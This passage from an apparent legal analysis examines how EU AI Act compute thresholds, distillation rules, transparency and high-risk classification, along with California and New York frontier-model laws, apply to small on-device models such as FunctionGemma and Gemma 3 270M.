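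Providers may also estimate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the average share of that speed in use. The Commission does this for Model H, a language model with one billion parameters. It starts with 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, assumes the chips ran at half their top speed, and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

That figure is hard to reconcile with the formula. A one-billion-parameter model would need about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times as many as any other model on the Commission's list. The chip hours probably include other work, such as running a larger model to help train the small one, or the chips may have run well below half speed. If Model H processed fewer than 17 trillion tokens, the formula would put its compute below the threshold, while the hardware estimate would put it at more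 than six times the threshold. The Commission allows an error of 30 percent in a provider's estimate, which is far too little to cover that gap.

### Why the Commission raised the threshold

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, records that the European Commission proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP when it consulted on its guidelines in April 2025. The final text, published that July, raised the threshold to 10^23 FLOP. In a footnote, the Commission explains that several of its original examples had used less than 10^23 FLOP, but that universities and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research. It decided that such models were a poor guide to what the AI Act should cover.

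Raising the threshold made a large difference to the smallest commercial models. At 9.7 × 10^21 FLOP, Gemma 3 270M would have been 3 percent below the original threshold, well inside the margin of error, and another 170 billion tokens of training would have put it over. It is far below the new threshold.

The research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that used more than 10^23 FLOP, and another 126 that possibly did, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you’ve developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

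The threshold is only an indicator, so a model's training compute does not settle whether it is a GPAI model. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP exceeds the threshold tenfold and produces text, but the European Commission does not regard it as a GPAI model if transcribing is all it does well. A model below the threshold can still qualify if it shows "significant generality". The Commission says such cases will be exceptional and gives no example of one. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) criticises the continued lack of a definition of "significant generality".

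FunctionGemma is unlikely to be one of them. Gemma 3 270M has some breadth, but the test also requires competence. TestingCatalog describes uses such as classifying text, picking out names and sorting queries, and says the model covers more than 140 languages. Google recommends FunctionGemma to developers who have a defined set of actions and are ready to fine-tune the model. Before fine-tuning, it failed most of the realistic function-calling tests described earlier.

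The European Commission treats anything a provider does to its own model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If Gemma 3 270M did qualify as a GPAI model, Google might therefore not be able to argue that FunctionGemma is a separate, narrower model. A different company that specialised Gemma 3 270M would face another test, based on how much the company had changed the model.

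By contrast, the developer of a model like Model C would have to show that, despite the compute, the model is not competent at a wide range of tasks. The guidelines set out a formal procedure for contesting a classification only at the higher threshold, so at the lower one the developer makes its own assessment and risks the Commission disagreeing.

### Compute inherited from a larger model

Developers often make a small model by distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Google used distillation in building Gemma 3. The student benefits from the teacher's training without repeating it, so its status under a compute threshold could depend heavily on whether the teacher's compute is counted too.

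In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission lists "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation" among the items that a provider need not count. DLA Piper, however, reads the guidelines as requiring developers to add the original model's training compute. On that reading, a distilled version of a GPAI model is itself a GPAI model, and many small models would fall under the rules because of their parent models.

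The list comes from a passage on "cumulative" compute, the broad measure used for the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. This measure generally includes everything that contributed to the model's capabilities, including the generation of private synthetic data. For the 10^23 threshold, the Commission uses a narrower measure, the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". If the teacher's training is outside the broad measure, including it in the narrow one would make little sense. DLA Piper's reading therefore seems wrong for distillation, although the guidelines are not binding and the EU's Court of Justice could disagree with them.

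DLA Piper says the same about compressed models, where its case is stronger. As the previous section explained, a compressed model has the original's parameters in rounded form, so the computation that set those parameters also produced the model on the phone. When the original provider compresses Model C to half its size in memory, the Commission's broad view of a model's lifecycle leads to the same result, and the compressed version still counts as Model C.

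A small model's compute total also depends on whether it reuses a large model's parameters or only learns from its outputs. Suppose a developer has trained a model with 10 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, using 6 × 10^23 FLOP. It now plans to train a 500-million-parameter version on one trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^21 FLOP. If the small model starts from random values and learns from the large model's outputs, the developer can leave out the large model's training, and the total is 3 percent of the lower threshold. If it starts from some of the large model's parameters, the Commission's broad measure includes the earlier training, and the total is six times the threshold.

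The Commission states the rule on reused parameters only for the broad measure. It probably also applies at the 10^23 threshold, because the earlier training directly updated parameters that are still in the model. Two small models that behave almost identically on a phone could then have different legal positions because of how their developer made them.

It is also unclear how to count the teacher's work during the student's training, since the teacher must also process the training text to provide outputs for the student to imitate. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), a paper on training families of language models efficiently, includes estimates of this work for Gemma 3 1B, which has one billion parameters. By the Commission's formula, the student's own training took about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, well below the threshold. Adding the teacher's processing brings the paper's estimate to 1.16 × 10^24,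 and adding the teacher's own training brings it to 4.49 × 10^24.

The middle figure is probably too high. It is about a third of the teacher's training compute, which is what the teacher would need to process its own training data, and the student's dataset is much smaller. But a lower estimate would still cross the threshold. If a 27-billion-parameter teacher processed the student's two trillion tokens once, that alone would take about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

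This could matter for FunctionGemma. If Gemma 3 270M learned all six trillion tokens from a teacher of that size, the teacher would have used 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than 30 times what the student used. Google has not disclosed whether it trained the model that way. The better reading is that the teacher's processing does not count at the lower threshold, because the European Commission's formula counts passes through the model being trained, and the Commission mentions the compute used to generate data only under the broad measure. Still, a teacher's outputs help determine every update to the student, and a regulator could argue that this is a direct contribution. The Commission could clarify this by adding a line to its annex.

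No small model will reach 10^25 FLOP through its own training in the near future. A model with one billion parameters would need about 1,700 trillion training tokens, more than 40 times as many as Model C. A small model could still be counted as reaching the threshold if its developer made it by pruning a very large model and keeping the remaining parameters, because the large model's training compute would be included. The developer could then try to show that the pruned model was far less capable than the most advanced models, which should not be difficult.

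### When fine-tuning makes someone a provider

A company that modifies somebody else's GPAI model can become the provider of a new one. According to the European Commission, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

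If the company retrains all of the parameters, the parameter count cancels out and the threshold is a third of the original number of training tokens. For Model C, that is 12 trillion tokens, or about 4.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The Commission made the threshold relative so that it would treat models of different sizes alike, because training on the same amount of extra data takes less compute for a small model.

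Very few app developers will come close to the one-third threshold. If the software company behind the example assistant fine-tunes on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, it trains on 30 million tokens. A third of Gemma 3 270M's reported training would be two trillion tokens, over 60,000 times as many. The company would probably not need to do this calculation, because the rule applies only to modifications of GPAI models. It would only have to check whether its own finished model was a GPAI model, and an assistant that turns on flashlights and sends emails is not.

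A company that neither knows nor can estimate the original compute uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a model like Model C, this is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or around nine trillion tokens, which would make the test slightly stricter than if the company knew the original compute.

DLA Piper objects that compute is a poor guide to how much a model has changed. Its lawyers have seen companies quickly alter open models' capabilities by fine-tuning them on modest datasets, using far less than a third of the original compute. FunctionGemma's test results, described in the previous section, support this objection, since a little fine-tuning made the model much better at some functions and worse at others.

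The guidelines leave room for this objection, because the underlying test is significant change and the one-third figure is only an indicator of it. The European Commission's published answers are less careful, stating that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they pass one-third. Most companies would take this to mean that they have nothing to assess below that figure.

A company that passes the threshold needs to cover only the modification and the new data in its documentation, copyright policy and training summary. The Commission expects few companies to pass it at present, and describes the rule as mainly intended for the future.

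### California and New York

The thresholds in the two American state laws are too high to cover small models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. The governor signed its original version in December 2025 and an amended version, much closer to California's law, in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two laws.

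Both define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a range of tasks. Any frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a frontier model, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions. A "large" frontier developer, which together with its affiliates has annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of its risk assessments.

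| Rule | Compute threshold | Company-size test | Multiple of Gemma 3 270M's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GPAI model | 10^23 FLOP | None | About 10 |
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | None | About 1,000 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Extra duties above $500 million in revenue | About 10,000 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Extra duties above $500 million in revenue | About 10,000 |

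Cooley also describes differences between the states. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and California gives them 15 days, but both require a report within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York also charges large frontier developers a fee to help fund the regulator.

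The original version of the New York law also covered any model distilled from a frontier model. A 270-million-parameter student of a large enough teacher could therefore have counted as a frontier model, whatever its own training had cost. The legislature removed that clause, so New York, like the European Commission, does not treat a distilled model as large merely because its teacher was.

The revenue test does not cover small models either. Google's revenue is far above $500 million, but that only determines how much it must do about its frontier models. The software company has no frontier model.

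Congress may replace these laws. Cooley reported in March 2026 that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws with federal law. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, put forward a draft that would do so for three years, but a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

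The state laws were still in place in December. Smith (2026) argues in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the Democrats' midterm gains will not end the patchwork of state rules but could lead to a federal standard. The wording of any pre-emption clause would matter more to the maker of a phone assistant than whether SB 53 or the RAISE Act survives. A clause limited to frontier models would not affect the assistant, but one covering AI in general could remove state rules that do apply to it.

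### What compute can and cannot measure

The best argument for compute thresholds is that developers can apply them before training a model, when capability tests are impossible. A company planning a large training run has to reserve chips in advance and can work out from its plans whether it will cross the threshold. The European Commission relies on this. A provider must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold, which may be before training has finished.

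Compute thresholds are also easy to apply. A small company can multiply three numbers and learn that it probably has no duties as a model provider, without paying for an evaluation. The Commission wanted conditions that were simple to check because so many companies would have to check them. It has said it will keep looking for other measures and may use benchmarks in future.

The Commission's own figures show the weaknesses just as clearly. Compute measures the work that went into training, which is only loosely related to a model's size, as Model A and Model C show. It also captures little of what happens after training, when fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour with little extra compute. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same level of ability with less compute, so more capable models gradually fall below a fixed threshold. The Commission can adjust the thresholds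 to keep up, provided it notices these improvements in time.

These weaknesses are tolerable in a filter for frontier risk. California and New York are concerned with catastrophes in which a frontier model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. To count, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Very large training runs are a reasonable place to look for models that could do such things. The filter will miss some dangerous models, but it also excludes thousands of harmless ones.

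Low-compute models do cause harm, as critics point out. But Puri's calculations for fraud and disinformation, described in the previous section, support using other tools against deliberate misuse rather than lowering the compute threshold.

For accidents, compute is an even worse guide. More training tends to make a model of a given size more reliable. A developer who trained a 270-million-parameter model on 65 trillion tokens would probably have a better assistant than one who stopped at six trillion, but only the first, more careful developer would cross the EU threshold and take on its duties. The American definitions also exclude widespread small accidents, whatever their total cost, because a million misdirected payments on a million phones are not a single incident.

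### Oversight or design

Lawmakers seem to have left most small models out on purpose. The European Commission says it based its threshold on a recital to the AI Act that associates general-purpose ability with models that have at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. The Commission then raised the threshold tenfold from a level that the smallest commercial models would nearly have reached. New York's legislature deleted a clause that could have covered small distilled models.

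The reasons behind the duties mostly support that choice. Systemic risk, by definition, comes from the most advanced models, so it would be odd to require the developer of an assistant that turns on a phone's flashlight to assess it. Incident reporting for GPAI models also begins only at 10^25 FLOP. Requiring a report to the Commission each time a 270-million-parameter model chose the wrong contact would produce a great many reports about problems that the app's developer could fix.

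The duty to inform companies that build on a model is harder to explain in this way. The Commission's justification is that those companies need to understand a model to integrate it and meet their own obligations. That need does not depend on training compute, so the threshold excludes small models for a reason that has little to do with the duty's purpose. A company connecting FunctionGemma to an email account needs to know how often the model picks the wrong function as much as a company using a model a hundred times larger does, and perhaps more, given the error rates.

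## EU AI Act duties that depend on use instead of model size

Most of the AI Act has no compute threshold. Its prohibitions, transparency duties and high-risk requirements depend mainly on what a product does and the purpose its provider intends for it. The same legal tests apply to a phone assistant built on a 270-million-parameter model as to one built on a model a thousand times larger.

The Act generally exempts AI systems that developers release under free and open-source licences. But Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that the exemption does not extend to prohibited practices, transparency duties or high-risk systems.

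### Prohibited practices

The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists the nine practices that Article 5 bans. They include harmful manipulation, social scoring, and inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Some of these practices need very little computing power. A company that sold an app for judging call-centre workers' moods from their voices could break the emotion rule with a model far smaller than FunctionGemma.

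Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on "nudification" apps, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). These apps turn ordinary pictures of people into fake nude ones. The ban covers realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexual activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material.

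The European Union's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), added this ban and set out when a provider breaks it. A provider breaks it by offering a system made to produce such material. A provider also breaks it by offering a system with a different purpose if the system's design makes such material a foreseeable and reproducible result, users can get it without significant technical changes, and the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards. The Omnibus's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output.

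A small language model cannot draw a picture, but it could be the part of an app that reads the user's request and calls an image generator. The ban applies to the whole system, regardless of the size of each model inside it.

Running an AI system on the device does affect which safeguards are practical. A provider that offers its system through a website can watch for misuse and respond to it, and the Omnibus suggests that such providers might do so. The maker of an app that works entirely on the phone usually can't see how people use it after the download, so its safeguards have to be in the app from the start. The Omnibus therefore requires only those later corrections that are reasonable given how the provider distributes the system.

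The ban also applies to deployers who use a system for this purpose, but purely personal use does not make someone a deployer. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home therefore does not break the AI Act, although criminal law may well apply. In practice, the ban mainly constrains the companies that supply the tools.

The maximum fine for breaching the AI Act's ban on AI nudification is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported. It is too early to call the ban a failure. The Commission is still consulting on guidelines for it, until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder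 AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

Article 5 does little about accidents. An assistant that pays the wrong Sam has not manipulated anybody, and neither has its maker.

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the Act have applied since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus did not postpone the duty to disclose AI interactions (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The two duties that matter most for small on-device models both fall on the provider.

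The provider of a system that interacts directly with people must design it so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video must also mark the output as artificial in a form that software can read. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had four extra months, until 2 December, to add the marking. According to Jarovsky, a provider that fails to mark output can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

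The owner of the example assistant installed it and speaks to it, so the AI's involvement is obvious to the owner, but it may not be obvious to people who receive the owner's emails. If the assistant only sends words the owner dictated, the recipient is dealing with the owner. If an update lets the assistant answer replies by itself, the recipient is conversing with an AI system, and the software company should design the product to disclose that.

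Article 50 exempts systems from the marking duty if they help with standard editing or do not substantially change the user's input. A model that copies a dictated sentence into an email should therefore not have to mark the text, but one that expands "tell Sam I'm late" into three paragraphs of apology probably does. A function call is technically text too, but the better reading is that the duty does not apply to it, since only the phone's own software reads it and marking it would serve little purpose.

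These duties require that people be told AI is involved, which may make them more careful, but they do not require the assistant to choose the correct recipient.

### The product route to high-risk status

A system can be high-risk because it affects the safety of a regulated product, or because its provider intends it for one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) explain both routes. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

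The product route normally requires three things:

- a product under one of the EU safety laws that the Act lists in Annex I, which cover toys, lifts, medical devices and radio equipment, among others;
- an AI system that is a safety component of that product, or is itself such a product;
- a legal requirement that an outside body assess the product before its manufacturer can sell it.

A phone is radio equipment, so it counts as a regulated product. The example assistant is an app, not radio equipment, so it could be high-risk by this route only as a safety component of the phone.

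Before the Omnibus, the Act defined a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property. The Omnibus narrowed the first part of this definition, so a component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A new paragraph in Article 6 adds that a system does not qualify if people use it solely for purposes such as non-safety aspects of user assistance, automation or convenience. Turning on a flashlight or adding a calendar event fits that description almost exactly.

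The amended Article 3(14) keeps the part about malfunction, and another new paragraph in Article 6 provides that a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component despite the exclusion for convenience. The Omnibus therefore did not take every convenience feature out of the high-risk category. The change is also smaller than it may appear, because the Commission's May draft, which still quoted the old definition, already treated comfort, convenience and automation as non-safety functions.

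The new wording leaves it unclear whether a convenience feature is a safety component if its failure could endanger only property, for example by starting a fire in an empty shed. Article 3(14) covers both people and property, but the paragraph that overrides the exclusion for convenience mentions only "health and safety".

The European Commission gives two examples of the malfunction test. Software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently is a safety component if its failure could cause carbon monoxide or an explosion, even though it has no safety function. Software that learns when a family likes the heating on is not a safety component, because its failure would cause only discomfort or a higher bill. Either could use a very small model.

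In the draft, endangerment means an increase in hazard, which excludes reputational harm, inconvenience and purely financial loss. A payment to the wrong Sam, however large, therefore does not make the example assistant a safety component. Deleting 200 photos probably doesn't either. The draft counts loss of property as a harm, but its test is for a safety hazard, and losing holiday pictures is hard to describe as one.

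Sharing Anna's home address is a harder case, because it could put her in physical danger if the sender of the message is someone she is hiding from. An emergency call is harder still. Suppose the software company lets the assistant make phone calls, and a user who has fallen says "Call an ambulance", but the model opens the Wi-Fi settings instead, an error of the kind described earlier. The draft requires more than a theoretical possibility of danger, and the company could reply that the user can normally dial by hand, but that argument is weak when the user cannot reach the screen.

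Even then, the assistant would not be high-risk by the product route, which covers only products that need an outside assessment. The Commission notes that manufacturers of radio equipment can assess its safety themselves, without having to follow harmonised standards, the official technical standards that EU product laws rely on. Radio equipment may need an outside assessment for other reasons, such as its use of the radio spectrum, but the Omnibus now excludes assessments required solely for reasons other than health and safety.

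This is a firmer basis for the result than the definition of a safety component, because it does not depend on predicting how an assistant might fail. It also applies to other radio equipment. Under the draft, a smart thermostat covered by the radio equipment rules could contain a safety component if its failure endangered someone's health. The thermostat would still not be high-risk unless another law required an outside assessment of its safety.

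Whether a small model is high-risk can depend on the product it goes into. Toy law, for example, requires an outside assessment for some toys but lets the manufacturer avoid it by following harmonised standards. In the Commission's view, taking this option does not change the toy's classification. The same model could therefore be high-risk in a toy where its failure could injure a child, but not in a phone. The Commission gives music recommendation as an example of a harmless toy feature.

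### The use route and intended purpose

Annex III covers only certain uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. In employment, for instance, it includes analysing job applications and evaluating candidates, but not booking a meeting room.

Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, including the "specific context and conditions of use". The provider's instructions, advertising, sales material and technical documentation are the evidence of that purpose. The Act distinguishes it from reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour.

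The advantage of this kind of test is that a company can apply it before launch and largely controls the answer. That control is also a weakness, because two companies could sell identical software and face very different duties if only one of them mentioned recruitment in its brochure.

A system within Annex III can still escape high-risk status under Article 6(3), if it poses no significant risk of harm. The exemption is available to a system that its provider intends for one of the following:

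- a narrow procedural task;
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- a task that prepares for an assessment covered by Annex III.

A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its reasoning before launch and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus reduced the information providers have to register.

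The exemption is never available if the system profiles people, even if the model is small or the score it produces is tentative. The Act uses EU data protection law's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, health or reliability. The exemption is therefore much less useful for products that judge individuals.

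Splitting a product into parts should not help a provider avoid these duties. The May draft treats linked components as a single system when they serve one high-risk purpose. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, highlights interconnected systems among the draft's subjects. Suppose one small model extracts work experience from CVs, a second scores it, and ordinary code sorts the scores. The provider could describe the extracting model on its own as preparatory, but the whole product ranks people. This matters particularly for small models because developers often make up for their limits by giving several of them one narrow task each.

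The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that date, released its draft on 19 May, and took comments until 23 July. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission was due to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. It had apparently not done so by early December, so the positions in the draft could still change.

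### The example assistant

The example assistant is clearly not a high-risk system. The product route does not apply because it covers only products that require an outside assessment. Annex III does not list any of the assistant's original seven functions, or deleting photos, sending payments or sharing contacts. It does list creditworthiness assessments, but transferring money on the owner's instruction does not involve assessing anyone's creditworthiness.

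A recruiter could use the assistant to email candidates without changing this result, because sending an invitation does not evaluate anyone. The result would change if the software company began advertising the assistant as a way to choose between candidates. If someone else repurposed the assistant to choose between candidates, that person might take on the provider's duties, as the next section discusses.

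The Act's heaviest requirements therefore do not apply to the product involved in the three accidents described earlier. The Commission can add uses to Annex III without new legislation, but only within the areas the annex already covers, so adding phone assistants as a category would almost certainly require an amendment to the Act. An assistant that makes payments would nevertheless fit several of the criteria the Commission must consider, including how far a system acts by itself, whether a person can override it, how many people it may harm, and how easily anyone can reverse the result.

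There are good reasons not to make that amendment. The high-risk requirements suit products that decide who gets a job or a loan, but they would be excessive for software that mostly does simple tasks such as turning on a flashlight. Still, the Act has little between those requirements and a duty to disclose that AI is involved. For example, it does not require ordinary assistants to show a confirmation screen before making a payment.

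### A small model that ranks job applicants

Suppose another company fine-tunes the same 270-million-parameter model to rank job applicants. The software runs on a recruiter's laptop and no application leaves the machine, but processing the applications locally does not affect the software's classification under the Act.

This product will clearly be high-risk once the rules apply. Annex III covers evaluating job candidates, and the European Commission gives CV-sorting software as a standard example. The company cannot use the Article 6(3) exemption, because ranking people by how well they are likely to do a job is profiling. This is true even if a recruiter makes the final choice, because the bar on the exemption depends on what the system does with personal data.

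More modest products leave some room for argument. Software that checks whether each application includes a phone number performs a narrow procedural task and does not evaluate anyone. Software that summarises each CV for a recruiter is harder to classify. If it only shortens the text, the company can argue that it prepares for a person's assessment. If it highlights "strong" experience, it has started to evaluate the applicant. A small model may do this even if the company did not intend it to, because leaving out an applicant's best job has much the same effect as giving a low score.

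The company will have to manage risks throughout the product's life, keep technical documentation, and test the product against metrics and probability thresholds that it has set in advance. A later section covers its logging and incident duties. The Act does not set a minimum accuracy, so a ranking model that is right 85 percent of the time is not automatically unlawful, but the company must judge the remaining risk acceptable and be able to defend that judgement.

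The data requirements may be the hardest for a company that starts from someone else's model. Training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The company can check the CVs it used for fine-tuning, but not the trillions of tokens Google used to pretrain the model, and it is unclear how responsible it is for them. It can at least test the finished product for bias. The Omnibus allows providers to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, for this purpose under strict conditions, including that they delete the data once they have corrected the bias.

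### A general assistant marketed for everything

A company might put a small model behind a chat window and advertise it as an assistant for everything its customers do, at home and at work, without mentioning recruitment or any limits on its use. It is much less certain whether this product is high-risk.

Under the European Commission's draft, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category by describing its product vaguely. If its materials present the product as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the product can do. Terms of service that forbid using the product for recruitment would not be enough if the advertisements showed a manager comparing candidates.

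The company has a reasonable argument against this. The Act defines intended purpose by the specific context that the provider states, and a slogan about doing everything does not specify a context. The draft also separates intended purpose from foreseeable misuse, but then uses foreseeability to help decide what the purpose is. A court could find that the Commission has read the definition too broadly.

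There is still a strong practical case for the Commission's reading. If companies could avoid the full requirements by staying silent about a product's uses, one that honestly described its product as a recruitment tool would face them, while a competitor that said less would not. The reading is most convincing where the advertising invites professional use and the product accepts any text. It is much less convincing for an assistant with seven fixed functions and an exaggerated slogan, because the functions show what the product is for.

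Model size could matter indirectly here, because a company might argue that its model is too weak for ranking applicants to be "feasible". But a recruiter can still paste in five CVs and get a ranking, even if it is a bad one. It would be strange for poor performance to exempt the product from the rules for recruitment software.

The company can reduce the uncertainty with little effort by describing its product in the same limited way everywhere, from the app-store page to the technical documentation. That would probably change the classification without changing what the software can do. Making the assistant decline to compare job applicants would be more useful, although a small model may not do so reliably.

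### What applies before the high-risk rules

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. The postponement covers the classification rules in Article 6, so the company that ranks applicants has no high-risk duties yet.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight of the nine prohibitions, and the duty on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties |
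| 2 December 2026 | The nudification ban, and the marking duty for systems on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for regulated products |

The main reason for the delay was that the harmonised standards were not ready. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the law. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By the time of that update, they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the others. The template for the fundamental-rights assessments that some deployers will have to carry out is also unfinished, and the Commission is taking comments on it until 15 January 2027, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter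 #115* (2026).

Until December 2027, the AI Act does little to regulate the applicant-ranking product. The Act's prohibitions are in force but do not cover the product. The transparency duties may have little effect, since applicants never interact with the software. The company must support its staff's AI literacy. For now, data protection and discrimination law are the applicants' main protection.

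The delay may last longer for products that launch early. The high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus explains that one lawful sale or first use before that date also exempts later copies of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

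A company could therefore release its ranking software in November 2027 and keep selling it to private employers without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it left the design largely unchanged, which is unusual for software. Whether retraining the model counts as a significant change is likely to be disputed. The earlier tests showed that teaching FunctionGemma new functions can make it worse at its original ones. Even if the app looked the same to users, a regulator could reasonably treat the changed behaviour as a new design.

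## Who owes the EU AI Act duties and who supervises them

When a product falls under some part of the AI Act, who has duties and which authority supervises them depend largely on who built what. In the example assistant, the model passes from Google to the software company and then to the phone's owner, and two of those three usually have no duties under the Act.

### From Google to the phone

Google places a model on the EU market when it first supplies it there in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. Freshfields, a law firm, lists release through a public repository among the European Commission's examples of placing a GPAI model on the market. FunctionGemma is unlikely to be a GPAI model, so publishing it probably does not make Google its provider. It probably does not make Google an "operator" either, which is the collective term on the Commission's page of definitions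 for the parties the Act regulates, even though Google knows more about the model than anyone else.

The software company is easier to classify because it developed an AI system and offers it under its own name. It would still be the provider if it had paid a contractor to write the app, since the definition includes anyone who has a system developed. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025), a legal study, notes that deciding how much control a company must have over outsourced work to meet this definition takes careful analysis. A company that commissions an assistant to its own specification should qualify, but one that buys a finished assistant and changes the logo may not.

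### A product without a deployer

The phone's owner is a deployer only when using the assistant professionally. The Act excludes private use twice, in slightly different words. The definition of a deployer leaves out use in "a personal non-professional activity", while Article 2(10), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints, exempts people whose activity is "purely" personal. The difference is probably small, because someone who is not a deployer does not need the exemption, but the extra word could matter for a message to a client who is also a friend.

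Whether someone is a deployer depends on the activity, not on the person or the phone. A self-employed plumber is a deployer when she dictates an invoice, but not when she sends a birthday message with the same app. If she works for a firm that has its staff use the assistant, the firm is the deployer.

In the three accidents described earlier, the user deleted photos, paid someone called Sam and listened to a message. If these were private activities, none of the accidents involved a deployer, and a rule addressed to deployers would not have covered any of them. The software company would be the only party that has duties under the Act and can also change the product. If it goes out of business, the app may keep working because it does not need the company's server, but nobody will be left to perform those duties.

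For now, the exclusion makes little difference to the example assistant, because professional users also have few duties. They must support their staff's AI literacy, but under the European Union's Omnibus they need not guarantee any particular level of it. Most of a deployer's duties, such as monitoring how the system operates, apply only to high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise even those duties as too light, because deployers are closest to what an agent does in the real world. This is a good argument when an employer runs a recruitment agent, but it is weak when applied to a phone's owner, who can rarely change how the assistant works.

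Anna, whose address the assistant sent to a stranger, has no role under the Act either. She can complain to a market surveillance authority, one of the national bodies that check products on sale. But the Act gives individuals no right to sue, as Gardhouse and colleagues note. Her complaint would also have to identify a breach of the Act, and sending someone's address to the wrong person is not in itself a breach.

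### When another company becomes the provider

The provider of a high-risk system can change after the system goes on sale. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it does one of the following:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently;
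- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards;
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

Article 25 makes another business the provider only if the system ends up high-risk. A phone shop that sold the example assistant under its own brand would not become the provider, because the assistant is not high-risk. The software company also does not take over Google's role under Article 25 by fine-tuning FunctionGemma, because FunctionGemma is a model and the article covers only systems. The company is a provider because it built a system.

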